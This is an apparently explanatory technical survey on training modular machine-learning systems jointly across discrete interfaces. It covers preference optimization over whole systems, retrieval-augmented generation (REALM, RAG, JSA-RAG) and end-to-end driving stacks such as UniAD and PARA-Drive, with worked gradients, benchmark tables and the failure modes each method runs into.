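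These predictions go out of date whenever another module changes, so Wu and colleagues keep updating them on small batches of new data and accept a change only if it improves the system's score on a validation set. Across five systems, the method outperformed strong baselines by an average of 11.92%. They prove that, under fairly strict assumptions, it converges to a point where changing any one module would not help. Changing two modules together might still help, and may be necessary when the modules have co-adapted.

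### Learning from preferred runs

Wang and colleagues' SysDPO instead trains on comparisons between the outputs of the whole system. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a single language model on pairs of answers where people or a program have marked one as better. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the original model so that the trained model doesn't drift too far from it.

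The extension relies on the same product rule as REINFORCE. If s is a complete run of the system, including every intermediate message, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each module's output given that module's input. The loss for a preferred run s⁺ and a rejected run s⁻ is

L = −ln σ( β ln [p(s⁺)/p₀(s⁺)] − β ln [p(s⁻)/p₀(s⁻)] )

where p₀ is the frozen copy, β sets how strongly the loss reacts to departures from it, and σ is the function 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithms turn the products into sums, so ordinary gradient descent can update every module at once, even if they exchange plain text.

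Suppose the preferred run used passage 2 and got the answer right, and the rejected run used passage 1 and got it wrong. At the start of training, this pair lowers the first logit by β/2 times the step size and makes the answerer more likely to repeat its right answer. But intermediate choices are preferred or rejected according to the final result. Among pairs in which the runs used different passages and only one was right, about 10% train the chooser in the wrong direction, toward passage 1, because it happened to work while passage 2 failed (probability 0.06, against 0.56 for the reverse).

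This version, SysDPO-Direct, needs a dataset that records the intermediate messages. Most preference datasets contain only questions and final answers, so Wang and colleagues also built SysDPO-Sampling. It generates a few likely and distinct intermediate messages for each question and adds up the probabilities of reaching the final answer through each, as in the earlier sum over passages but with only a few options. Two messages were enough in their tests, and using four did not improve the results.

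They tested the direct version on a language model that wrote three captions and an image generator that illustrated them. The images were supposed to show an attribute increasing step by step, for example a cat becoming angrier.

| What trained | Sequences in the right order |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Image generator only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| Both | 73% |
| Nothing, but keeping the best of four attempts | 67% |

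Training both clearly helped more than training either alone. But the automatic scorer that labelled the training pairs also graded the test, so some of the gain may reflect that scorer's quirks. Generating four sequences and keeping the one the scorer rated highest did slightly better than training the language model alone.

The second test used two small language models, one to draft an answer and the other to revise it. The jointly trained pair won 19.8% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred answers, compared with 18.1% when only the second model was trained, 16.6% when the two were trained separately, and 12.8% when neither was trained. The evaluation used 193 questions, so joint training led separate training by about six questions and training only the second model by about three. The results show that preference training can work across a text interface, but they are weak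 evidence that joint training beats the alternatives.

### Which barriers remain

The methods differ most in how much access they need to the modules that come after the interface:

| Method | What it needs from later modules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summing over options | The probability of the right answer under every option | Cost, or bias if the sum is cut short |
| REINFORCE | Only the final score | High variance |
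| Straight-through, Gumbel-softmax | Derivatives with respect to their input | Bias |
| Trained stand-in | Many examples of inputs and outputs, or of scores | Errors in the imitation |
| SysDPO-Direct | Recorded outputs, plus probabilities for any module in training | Lucky or unlucky runs mislabel intermediate choices |

The most common barrier is the amount of computation that sampling requires. Most of the methods need many attempts, and each attempt may involve several large models, searches and tool calls. Aligning the two small models with SysDPO took about 30 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Training can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the gradient estimator. When Cao, Wu and colleagues also trained the part of the retriever that encodes passages, they had to rebuild the index of 24 million passages, which took six hours each time. Doing so every 100 steps in a run of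 20,000 steps would have added 1,200 hours.

Delayed reward requires even more samples. Williams extended REINFORCE to a single reward at the end of an episode, which multiplies the directions from every step. The estimate stays unbiased, but each choice picks up noise from all the others. If our chooser and answerer handle ten independent questions and the only reward is the number answered correctly, the signal for a given choice needs about 157 attempts to reach two standard errors, instead of 13.

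Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Agent Lightning* that many real-world settings provide only a final reward. Their framework records each call to a language model inside an existing agent, assigns it a share of the final reward and trains on it as if it were a separate task. It can also add intermediate rewards for events such as a successful tool call. These rewards arrive sooner, but they bring back the problem of step rewards that don't quite match the final goal.

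Modules that engineers can reach only through an API, an interface for sending requests to someone else's server, are harder to train. An API need not hide the weights. Luo and colleagues serve the model they are training through one, so that the agent's code hardly has to change. But a commercial provider usually keeps the weights private, and nobody outside can update the model without them. The other modules can still be trained around the closed model. REINFORCE allows this because it treats the closed model as part of the environment, and SysDPO-Direct does because a frozen module has the same probability in p and p₀ and so drops out of the loss. The closed model's prompt can also be adjusted, as in *Optimas*. Joint training therefore leaves the closed model's weights unchanged, but the other modules can still become dependent on its peculiarities, which the provider may change at any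 time.

Separate ownership is probably the strongest barrier, for organizational rather than mathematical reasons. Two companies can train their modules together without sharing weights, code or even the text of their training data. With REINFORCE, each can update its own module using a record of that module's inputs and outputs and one score per attempt. But a supplier with a thousand customers has little reason to tune its service to one customer's score, and a customer may not want to reveal that score. Customers may still put some of the same pressure on suppliers indirectly, by keeping the services that improve their results and dropping the others. This selection would be much slower than training and would favor services that work well with many different partners.

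A discrete interface therefore makes joint optimization harder but doesn't prevent it. The added difficulty can be small when there are few options and large when a long chain of choices earns a single reward. Training can also become impractical if the system almost never succeeds. A text interface alone isn't enough to keep modules independent. Freezing a module's weights, or not training it on the system's score, protects that module directly, whatever passes across the interface.

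## Training a retriever and a text generator together

Retrieval systems are one of the easier cases of joint training across a discrete interface because they have only two modules and training can sum over a few passages instead of waiting for successful attempts. Researchers have built many versions since 2020 and frozen different parts, which helps show what joint training contributes.

### One training step

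*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides a retriever into an encoder that turns text into vectors, an index that quickly finds nearby vectors, and a database that holds the passages. Only the encoder has weights. The index stores the vectors that the document encoder produced for each passage, so it goes out of date when that encoder changes.

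For a question x with a known answer y, one training step goes as follows:

1. The query encoder turns the question into a vector q. A document encoder has already turned each passage z into a vector d(z).
2. The index returns the k passages with the highest scores, where the score s(z) is the inner product of q and d(z). A softmax turns the scores into prior probabilities p(z | x), meaning probabilities that don't yet take the answer into account.
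3. The generator reads the question with each passage in turn and computes p(y | x, z), its probability of writing the known answer.
4. The system adds up the products p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) to get p(y | x).
5. Backpropagation finds the gradient of ln p(y | x), and the optimizer updates every module that isn't frozen.

Lewis and colleagues built two versions of step 4. RAG-Sequence adds up the probabilities of the whole answer under each passage, so a single passage has to support all of it. RAG-Token takes a new sum for each token (a word or piece of a word), so different passages can support different parts of the answer.

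### The retriever's gradient

Raising one passage's score raises its own prior and lowers the others. With a softmax, the slope of p(z | x) with respect to s(z) is p(z | x) × (1 − p(z | x)), and the slope of any other passage's prior is −p(z | x) times that prior. Substituting these into the sum and dividing by p(y | x), as the derivative of a logarithm requires, gives

∂ ln p(y | x) / ∂s(z) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − p(z | x)

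By Bayes' rule, the first term is the posterior p(z | x, y), the probability that the system used passage z given that it produced the right answer. The gradient is therefore the posterior minus the prior.

The two passages from the previous section had priors of 0.6 and 0.4 and answer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, so p(y | x) is 0.40. Passage 1 has a posterior of 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30 and a gradient of 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. Passage 2 has a posterior of 0.70 and a gradient of +0.30. A step of size 1 on the scores lowers the prior of passage 1 from 0.60 to about 0.45. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient in the equivalent form [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − 1] × p(z | x), which shows that a passage's score rises whenever its answer probability is above the weighted average, p(y | x).

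The gradient of the expected reward for passage 1 was −0.12. Taking the logarithm of the expected reward divides that gradient by the current chance of success, 0.40, which gives −0.30. If the answer probabilities were ten times smaller, at 0.02 and 0.07, the expected-reward gradient would shrink to −0.012, but the posterior would still be 0.30 and the gradient of the logarithm −0.30. So the retriever can learn even while the system almost never answers correctly, which is when training on outcome rewards tends to fail. However, this method requires a reference answer and the probability the generator assigns to it.

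The gradient for the query vector q is the sum of the passage vectors, each multiplied by the gradient for that passage's score. Here that is 0.30 × (d₂ − d₁), so q moves toward passage 2 and away from passage 1. If d₁ is (1, 0), d₂ is (0, 1) and q starts at (0.41, 0), a step of size 1 takes q to (0.11, 0.30). If the document encoder is training too, the passage vectors also move.

The generator's gradient is the average of its ordinary gradients on each passage, weighted by the passages' posterior probabilities. In the example, passage 2 gets 70% of the weight and passage 1 gets 30%, so the generator trains mostly on passages it already uses well. Each module's update therefore depends on the other module, just as the slope for multiplier A contained b.

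### REALM, RAG and the systems that followed

Guu and colleagues trained their retriever before it had seen any questions. They hid a name or date in a sentence, and the system had to fill it in using a collection of 13 million Wikipedia passages. In one example, the language model BERT, without retrieval, gave the missing word "Fermat" a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. With a passage about Fermat primes the probability was close to 1, and the weighted sum over the eight candidate passages was 0.129. If the other seven contributed almost nothing, this passage had a prior of about 0.13 and a posterior of about 1, so its gradient was about +0.87.

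Guu and colleagues designed parts of the training to keep the system from learning useless patterns. One of the eight candidates was an empty document, which received the credit when the model could fill in a sentence without retrieved text. They also excluded the passage that the sentence came from, because otherwise the retriever would have learned to search for matching strings. Hiding names and dates instead of random tokens raised the system's exact-match score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 32.3 to 38.2.

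All the weights changed during this pretraining. A second process re-encoded the 13 million passages to produce a new index about every 500 steps. Guu and colleagues then froze the document encoder and its index while fine-tuning the system on questions. Lewis and colleagues kept both frozen throughout training, but started from a retriever already trained on labelled passages for two of their question sets.

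A frozen document encoder makes it easy to replace the collection of passages. Lewis and colleagues built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018. They asked RAG about 82 positions, such as president of Peru, whose holders had changed between those dates.

| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 | 12% | 68% |

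The answers changed with the index, so the generator was relying on the passages for these questions. But the same document encoder produced both indexes, so the test replaced the data while keeping the same modules. An encoder from another training run might have produced vectors as incompatible with the query encoder as the mismatched multipliers were with each other.

*Atlas* (2022) trained its retriever jointly with the generator and compared several retriever losses, including RAG's. According to Cao, Wu and colleagues, it found no significant systematic differences between the losses. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) also notes that Atlas's retrieval side can be updated without changing the generator.

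REPLUG (2023) trains the retriever for a frozen language model. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Retrieval Augmentation for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, describe its method as distilling the language model's probabilities into the retriever, which means training the retriever to match them. Their own system, LAPDOG, finds short stories that can enrich a chatbot's persona and uses a similar method. The generator writes a reply with each story, a metric M(z) scores the reply against a reference, and the retriever learns to match the target

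t(z) = exp(M(z)/τ) / Σ exp(M(z′)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how heavily the target weights the best story. The metric does not have to be differentiable, and Huang and colleagues used the sum of three word-overlap measures.

If the retriever's temperature is 1, the gradient is t(z) minus the prior. The target t(z), unlike a posterior, doesn't depend on the prior. Suppose passage 2 in our example had a prior of only 0.01. Its posterior would be 0.03, giving a gradient of +0.02. With the answer probabilities as the metric and τ at 0.85, as in LAPDOG, the target would be 0.64 and the gradient +0.63. Distillation can therefore quickly promote a good passage that the retriever ranks low, provided the passage is among the candidates.

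### When the right passage is not among the candidates

With the shortcut in step 2, passages outside the top k get no direct signal. Suppose the priors are 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05, and the third passage is the best, with an answer probability of 0.95. The full gradient for its score is +0.06. If k is 2, the third passage gets no gradient, and the first and second get −0.30 and +0.30, as if the third didn't exist. The third passage's score can then rise only if the query vector happens to move toward it.

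With only one retrieved candidate (k = 1), the retriever learns nothing, like the chooser that kept only its most probable passage. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation via Joint Training* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a system that writes assertions, the lines in a software test that state the expected result. Its retriever looks up similar tests in existing code. With k = 1, accuracy on two datasets was 62.6% and 52.7%, close to the 63.2% and 52.0% from a pretrained retriever that never trained on the task. With k = 5, it was 64.6% and 56.3%.

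In JSA-RAG (2025), Cao, Wu and colleagues reduce the problem with a second retriever that exists only for training. This posterior retriever sees the reference answer along with the question, so it can find supporting passages that the ordinary retriever ranks low. It proposes a passage with probability r(z), and the system computes the weight

w(z) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / r(z)

If the new passage has a higher weight than the one the system currently holds, the system switches to the new passage. Otherwise, it switches with a probability equal to the new passage's weight divided by the current one's. After several rounds, the system uses the passages it held along the way as labels to train both retrievers and the generator, as in ordinary supervised learning.

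In the two-passage example, suppose the posterior retriever proposes each passage half the time, so the weights are 0.24 and 0.56. The system always accepts a move from passage 1 to passage 2 but accepts the reverse move 43% of the time. In the long run it holds passage 1 in 30% of rounds and passage 2 in 70%, which equal their posterior probabilities. The average gradient for passage 1 is therefore 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, the same as with the full sum. In practice, Cao, Wu and colleagues compute the probabilities only over the two retrievers' combined top-ten lists, so some bias should remain.

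The table compares JSA-RAG with plain RAG and with VRAG, an earlier method that also uses a posterior retriever but trains it with noisier or more biased gradients. All three used a generator with seven billion parameters. In the last column, recall is how often the top passage was the one GPT-4o had picked as most relevant.

| Method | Exact match, Natural Questions | Exact match, TriviaQA | Top-1 recall, TriviaQA |
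|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 50.5 | 72.8 | 36.0 |
| VRAG | 49.0 | 72.3 | 36.8 |
| JSA-RAG | 51.1 | 75.2 | 37.4 |

JSA-RAG did best, but it beat plain RAG by only about half a point on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, VRAG found better passages than RAG but gave slightly worse answers, so improving one module's metric didn't improve the system. Training the generator further to read ten passages at once, with the retriever frozen, added 1.3 points to JSA-RAG's score on Natural Questions, which is more than the new training method gained over plain RAG.

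Unfreezing the document encoder made a bigger difference. On OR-QuAC, a set of conversational questions with 68,000 passages, Cao, Wu and colleagues rebuilt the index every 100 training steps. Top-1 recall rose from 39.0 to 47.8 for plain RAG and from 40.4 to 49.4 for JSA-RAG. Each rebuild took under two minutes, and the training steps between rebuilds took about three. On Wikipedia, where frequent rebuilds were too slow, they tried intervals of 2,000 to 5,000 steps and saw only marginal gains.

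Some newer search agents train only the language model and keep the retriever frozen. In Search-R1 (2025), the model writes search queries as it reasons and is trained by reinforcement learning on the final answer. Freezing the retriever avoids rebuilding the index, but the model may learn to phrase its queries to suit one search engine.

The systems differ in which parts they train:

| System | Retriever | Generator or reader |
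|---|---|---|
| REALM, pretraining | Both encoders train, with regular new indexes | Trains |
| REALM, fine-tuning | Query encoder trains, document encoder frozen | Trains |
| RAG | Query encoder trains, document encoder frozen | Trains |
| Atlas | Trains | Trains |
| REPLUG | Trains | Frozen |
| RA-DIT (2023) | Trains in a separate update | Trains in a separate update |
| LAPDOG | Trains | Trains alone first, then with the retriever |
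| JSA-RAG, main experiments | Query encoder trains, document encoder frozen | Trains |
| Search-R1 | Frozen | Trains by reinforcement learning |

### How training goes wrong

Joint pretraining with an outdated index can give worse results than skipping joint pretraining. When Guu and colleagues refreshed REALM's index 30 times less often, exact match on Natural Questions fell from 38.2 to 28.7. A similar system without REALM's pretraining reached 31.3. The training process recomputed the probabilities of the retrieved passages with the latest weights, so the old vectors affected only which passages it retrieved. Even so, before fine-tuning, the retriever's top five passages contained the answer for only 15.1% of questions, compared with 38.5% under the normal schedule. Engineers can check whether an index is out of date by rebuilding it once and counting how many of the top passages change.

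A retriever can also collapse onto a few passages that it returns for almost every query. Huang and colleagues counted how many different stories their systems retrieved during testing, out of about 98,000:

| Retriever | Different stories retrieved |
|---|---|
| Trained as in RAG | 25 |
| Fixed | 1,351 |
| LAPDOG without random candidates | 738 |
| LAPDOG | 1,570 |

The collapse was hard to see in the final score. Averaged over three metrics, the RAG-trained system was only 0.35% worse than the same small generator without retrieval, while the system with the fixed retriever was 0.64% better and LAPDOG was 4.6% better. An engineer who looked only at the quality of the replies might have concluded that stories were of little use, without noticing that the retriever kept returning the same 25. To counter this, LAPDOG replaces each retrieved story with a random one half the time during training,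 so the generator sees a wider range of stories and the retriever gets feedback on ones it would not have chosen.

A third failure begins in the generator. If the retriever starts out poor, its passages have little to do with the question, and the generator learns to ignore them. The answer then has the same probability whichever passage the generator reads, so every posterior equals its prior and the retriever's gradient is zero. Guu and colleagues call this a cold-start problem. They avoid it by first training the retriever to match sentences with the documents they came from. A near-zero retriever gradient is one sign of the problem, and another is that replacing a passage hardly changes the answer's probability. (A generator that used its passages at first can also stop doing so later in training.)

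Even when a system works well, a correct answer doesn't prove that the retriever found a passage containing it. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, RAG still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Lewis and colleagues also had RAG write a quiz clue about Hemingway. The posterior over passages favored the relevant one at the start of each book title but flattened after the first token. The same language model could complete "The Sun Also Rises" from its opening words without retrieval, which suggests that the generator already had the titles stored in its parameters.

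### How much of the gain needs joint training

The most useful experiments train the generator in both conditions and change only how the retriever is trained. All scores below count only exact matches, though Zhang and colleagues call theirs accuracy.

| Experiment | Retriever frozen or trained separately | Joint training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, Natural Questions | 41.2 | 44.0 | 2.8 |
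| Lawton and colleagues, HotPotQA | 29.3 | 29.5 | 0.2 |
| Lawton and colleagues, PopQA | 40.6 | 41.6 | 1.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, smaller dataset | 64.2 | 64.6 | 0.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, larger dataset | 53.4 | 56.3 | 2.9 |

Joint training improved results by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The 0.4-point gain on Zhang and colleagues' smaller dataset is about 63 of 15,676 tests and could easily be chance, but the 2.9-point gain on the larger one is about 780 of 26,542 and probably isn't. But on FEVER, a fact-checking task, RAG was slightly more accurate with a fixed keyword search than with the jointly trained retriever (75.1% against 74.5%).

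On PopQA, a second question set that Lawton and colleagues used, training the retriever improved the answers substantially even when it was trained separately from the generator. Exact match was 12.6 before any training and 32.1 after they trained the generator alone. Adding a retriever trained separately on labelled passages raised it to 40.6. Joint training gained one more point but took 8.0 hours instead of 3.2. On HotPotQA, joint training produced a better retriever, with recall in the top five passages of 24.3%, compared with 21.4% after training on labels. But the better passages hardly improved the answers, and Lawton and colleagues suspect that larger batches would have helped the separately trained retriever.

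Guu and colleagues reset REALM's retriever, its reader or both to their state before joint pretraining, then fine-tuned the system as usual. Exact match was 31.3 with both modules reset, 37.4 with only the jointly pretrained retriever kept, 35.3 with only the jointly pretrained reader kept, and 38.2 with both kept. Most of the benefit therefore remained when the retriever was paired with a reader that hadn't been jointly pretrained with it. The retriever had apparently learned to find passages that were useful in general, not just to the reader it was trained with. However, the two modules could still adapt to each other during fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that one could replace a reader without further training.

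Differences of a few tenths of a point may also come from tuning. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes later work that tuned REALM thoroughly and found that the original hadn't been trained enough during fine-tuning. Joint training is harder to tune because the two modules may need different learning rates, which set the size of their update steps. Lawton and colleagues considered nine rates for each module. Tuning the modules separately takes 18 runs, but trying every combination takes 81, so for joint training they reused the rates from their two-phase experiments.

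Most of the accuracy gain in Lawton and colleagues' experiments didn't require joint training. Teaching the generator to use retrieved passages raised accuracy by 18 to 20 points, and this worked with a frozen retriever. Joint training is therefore optional when labelled passages are available, and it added at most about three points in these experiments.

The case for using the generator's feedback is stronger when nobody has labelled the passages and the pretrained retriever is a poor match for the collection. Cao, Wu and colleagues found that plain RAG training raised the retriever's top-1 recall from 10.5 to 23.2 on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions. They didn't test a retriever trained separately on labels, which might have done as well. Even without labels, the two modules can be trained one at a time. Lawton and colleagues' two-phase method does this and reached 41.0 on PopQA,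 within a point of full joint training.

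## Training a driving system from sensors to steering

Retrieved passages keep their meaning during joint training because they are fixed English text. When driving modules exchange vectors, the meaning of those vectors can change during training. Gradients pass directly through vectors without the sampling that a text interface requires, so a driving stack is fairly easy to train as a whole. Most jointly trained stacks still output object lists and maps that resemble an older system's interfaces, but the planner may no longer depend on them.

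### Four ways to get from cameras to a path

The main designs differ in what the planner receives and in how far back a driving error can change the weights.

| Design | What the planner receives | Where gradients flow |
|---|---|---|
| Classical stack | A list of objects with their predicted paths | Only within each module |
| Single network | Internal features with no assigned meaning | From the path back to the image features |
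| Modular network trained jointly | Learned vectors, from which other outputs also produce objects and maps | From the path and from each module's own labels |
| Stack with a differentiable planner or controller | Physical quantities, such as positions or predicted paths | From the driving error, through the planner or controller, into the learned module before it |

The classical stack can lose a whole object at an interface, as well as details about it. If the detector rates a shape as 45% likely to be a pedestrian and the cutoff is 50%, the planner receives nothing. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) call such thresholds a common bottleneck. Missing details can matter too. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that on a highway, hitting a ball may be less risky than braking sharply in front of other traffic.

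Testing modules separately also has limits. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, warn that researchers usually test prediction on perfect inputs and without a planner, so a better prediction score may not make the car drive better. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* adds that verifying modules one at a time becomes unreliable when prediction and planning influence each other. The whole loop can then behave badly even if every message is within its permitted range.

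A single network replaces the whole sequence and maps camera images directly to a path or steering command. Engineers usually train it to imitate human drivers, an idea that goes back to a 1989 project called ALVINN. The network doesn't reduce the images to a list of objects, which avoids losing information at that step but leaves engineers without a list to inspect.

### UniAD: modules connected by queries

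In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the modules while training them toward a common goal. Their system, UniAD, connects the modules with queries, which are vectors that collect information from other vectors. Roughly speaking, each query represents one thing in the scene. A track query, for example, represents a vehicle and contains the information about it that proved useful in training.

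UniAD produces a path as follows:

1. An encoder turns the camera images into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a grid of vectors laid over the ground around the car.
2. The tracking module uses queries to find other road users in the grid and follow them from frame to frame. An extra query represents the car itself.
3. The mapping module uses queries for lanes, dividers and crossings.
4. The motion module combines both sets of queries and predicts several possible paths for every road user. It updates the car's own query too, so the car can interact with the others.
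5. The occupancy module predicts which parts of the grid other road users will occupy over the next few time steps.
6. The planner combines the car's own query with a command (left, right or straight), reads the BEV features again, and outputs the path.

UniAD also turns its queries into boxes, lanes and predicted paths, which engineers can compare with labels. But the next module receives the queries themselves, so a vehicle tracked with low confidence isn't reduced to a box. The tracker doesn't need the non-differentiable clean-up steps of older trackers, so gradients can pass through it.

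Hu and colleagues had to adjust the motion module's training targets because the module relies on the output of an imperfect tracker. If the tracker places a vehicle a meter too far left, the predicted path would have to make an impossible sideways jump to match the recorded one. A smoothing step therefore produces a target path that a real vehicle could follow from the mistaken starting point.

UniAD's tracking and mapping modules train first, and then all the modules train together. According to Shanghai AI Laboratory's slides for *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, stable perception helps the second stage converge faster, and the BEV encoder is frozen in that stage. So although UniAD is a well-known end-to-end system, a planning error can change how it tracks vehicles but not how it turns camera images into BEV features.

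The occupancy forecast influences the path only at run time. UniAD adjusts the planned path τ̂ by searching for a path τ that minimizes

f(τ) = λ₁ × ‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ × (sum of penalties for nearby occupied cells)

Each penalty is a bell curve centered on an occupied cell. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of one meter and the planned path passes half a meter from the center of the only occupied cell. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the best path is 0.6 meters from the center. If λ₂ is five times as large as λ₁, the best path is 1.1 meters away, which leaves only 10 centimeters between the cell's center and the side of a car two meters wide. The occupancy forecast therefore moves the path away from obstacles but doesn't rule out a collision.

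Because this correction happens after training, the planning loss doesn't pass through the occupancy forecast, and the forecast takes its meaning from its own labels. (Joint training can still change the vectors that the occupancy module receives from the tracking and motion modules.)

The slides also summarize UniAD's ablations, experiments that add or remove modules to measure their effect. Tracking and mapping improved the motion forecasts, and the motion and occupancy modules each improved the other's results. However, removing a module takes away both the vectors it passes on and the training signal from its labels, so these ablations can't show which of the two caused the improvements.

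### PARA-Drive: modules side by side

Weng and colleagues built a framework in which they could switch modules on and off, rearrange them, and choose whether each one passed on its final outputs or its internal vectors. The system could plan well with the modules in sequence, in parallel, or in a mixture of both. The planner could also work from BEV features and a driving command alone, provided the other modules had helped to train those features.

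In PARA-Drive, the fully parallel version, the mapping, motion, occupancy and planning modules all read the same BEV features and pass nothing to one another. Compared with earlier systems on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, it reduced the error in the planned path by up to 28.8% and the collision rate by up to 43.3%. It also ran nearly three times as fast, and Weng and colleagues note that engineers can switch off modules at run time to save computation.

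This suggests that much of what a planner gains from the other modules comes from their labels, which shape the shared features during training. Training without the mapping module could make the planned path leave the lane or the road, sometimes without changing the path error or collision rate. But after training, PARA-Drive doesn't need a map or an object list to produce a path.

### Gradients through a planner or controller

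DiffStack and MIND-Stack keep physical quantities at the interface and make the software behind it differentiable. DiffStack (Karkus and colleagues, 2022) connects a module that predicts other vehicles' movements to a differentiable planner and controller, so the quality of the plan can train the predictor. A forecast error that would spoil the plan then counts for more than one that wouldn't affect it. But Jahncke and Betz write in *MIND-Stack* (2025) that DiffStack starts from correct object positions in a labelled dataset and doesn't output commands for the vehicle's actuators.

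MIND-Stack goes from sensor to steering, though on a simpler task. It drives a small model race car around a fixed track. A neural network estimates the car's pose, meaning its position and heading, from a laser scan and the previous pose. The Stanley controller, a standard formula for following a path, then computes

steering angle = k_h × heading error + arctan(k_e × sideways error / speed)

A simple model of the car predicts its position 0.02 seconds later, and the loss includes the car's squared distance from the intended path. Every step has a derivative, so the error in the car's path can train the network that estimates its pose.

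Jahncke and Betz trained and tested a separate network for each of six tracks. In simulation, training on the driving error reduced the average distance from the intended path by between 10% and 77%, with a mean reduction of 46%. On one of the two tracks they tried with the real car, the distance fell from 20.2 to 10.0 centimeters. On another track, they compared different combinations of training in simulation:

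| What trained on the driving error | Average distance from the path |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.8 cm |
| Pose network | 23.3 cm |
| Controller's k_h and k_e | 22.7 cm |
| Both | 20.0 cm |

Tuning just two numbers in the controller did about as well as retraining the entire pose network. Training both gave the best average, although the results varied by about two centimeters between laps.

The pose network improved the driving partly by no longer outputting the true pose. Suppose the car is 20 centimeters off the path and k_e is 1.8, when the ideal value would be 2.7. The network can produce the correct steering by outputting an offset of 30 centimeters, because 1.8 × 30 equals 2.7 × 20. But if an engineer later installs a controller with the ideal k_e, it will steer as if the car were 30 centimeters off the path. This is the same problem as with the two multipliers, except that the number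 at the interface is still labeled "position".

Jahncke and Betz acknowledge that a user can't tell whether the retrained network outputs the true pose or one that suits the controller, so they run an unaltered copy of the original network beside it. Their loss function also has an optional term that rewards the true pose, but they left it out for five of the six tracks. The pose remained a readable physical quantity throughout, but that wasn't enough to preserve its meaning.

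### Why replaying recorded drives misleads

The results for UniAD and PARA-Drive on nuScenes come from open-loop tests. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD's original evaluation included no closed-loop test. In an open-loop test, the system plans a path for each moment of a recorded drive, and a program compares that path with the one the human driver took. The system never controls the car, so even if its plan would have taken the car toward the curb, the next recorded image still shows the car where the human drove it.

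Li (2024) notes in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that recorded data has the advantage of containing complex traffic that is hard to simulate realistically. But the human driver's path is easy to predict from the car's own motion. If a program assumes that the car will keep its current speed, but the driver accelerates at 0.4 meters per second squared, the error after t seconds is ½ × 0.4 × t² meters, or 1.8 meters after three seconds. Averaged over the six half-second points in the nuScenes test, the error is 0.76 meters, compared with 0.83 meters for UniAD.

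AD-MLP, a small network with no perception, exploits this predictability by planning from the car's own state. Weng and colleagues retrained it because the public version had accidentally learned from the test answers. They then compared it with UniAD and with VAD, another jointly trained modular network.

| System | Path error, all frames | Collision rate, all frames | Path error, turns and lane changes | Collision rate, turns and lane changes |
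|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 0.56 m | 0.20% | 0.94 m | 0.94% |
| VAD | 0.78 m | 0.30% | 1.08 m | 0.34% |
| UniAD | 0.83 m | 0.40% | 0.99 m | 0.15% |

AD-MLP, which couldn't detect other vehicles, had the lowest path error and collision rate over all frames, largely because most of the recordings show cars going straight. On turns and lane changes, it still had the lowest path error but collided about six times as often as UniAD. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 686 such frames, and the rates correspond to roughly six frames with collisions for AD-MLP and one for UniAD at a typical point in the forecast. Still, the comparison shows that path error is a poor guide to safety.

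Differences in scoring had also distorted earlier comparisons. The published path errors were 1.03 meters for UniAD and 0.72 for VAD, but the gap was partly due to VAD's score at three seconds averaging in the smaller errors from earlier moments. When Weng and colleagues scored both systems the same way, the errors were 0.95 and 0.91 meters. The old collision check ignored the direction the car was facing and divided the road into half-meter cells, so it found collisions in 0.38% of cases even when given the human drivers' own paths. Correcting both problems reduced that figure to zero.

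### What happens when the system has to drive

In a closed-loop test, the system's own steering determines what its cameras show next, so small errors can accumulate. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured how much this matters as training data grows. They trained a simple single network to imitate human drivers on datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours, drawn from more than ten countries. The network predicted the car's path over the next three seconds from front-camera images, a driving command and the car's current motion. They left out the car's earlier positions because these can reveal a lot about where it will go next.

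Open-loop error fell steadily with more data. For the smaller of two networks, the error at the end of the predicted path, relative to its value after 16 hours of data, followed the curve

relative error = 0.543 + 1.358 × (hours)^(−0.396)

With 8,192 hours, the formula gives about 0.58, close to its floor of 0.543 for unlimited data. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours. Their forecasts were probably optimistic, since a curve fitted to the smaller datasets had predicted that 4,793 hours would give the accuracy that actually took 8,192. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so part of the limit came from the network's size.

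Closed-loop performance, by contrast, stopped improving after 256 hours of training data. In a realistic simulator, the researchers measured how far the car drove before leaving the drivable area on two highway routes with little traffic. The distance stalled at around one kilometer, or one failure every 36 seconds at 100 kilometers per hour. A larger planning module didn't help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

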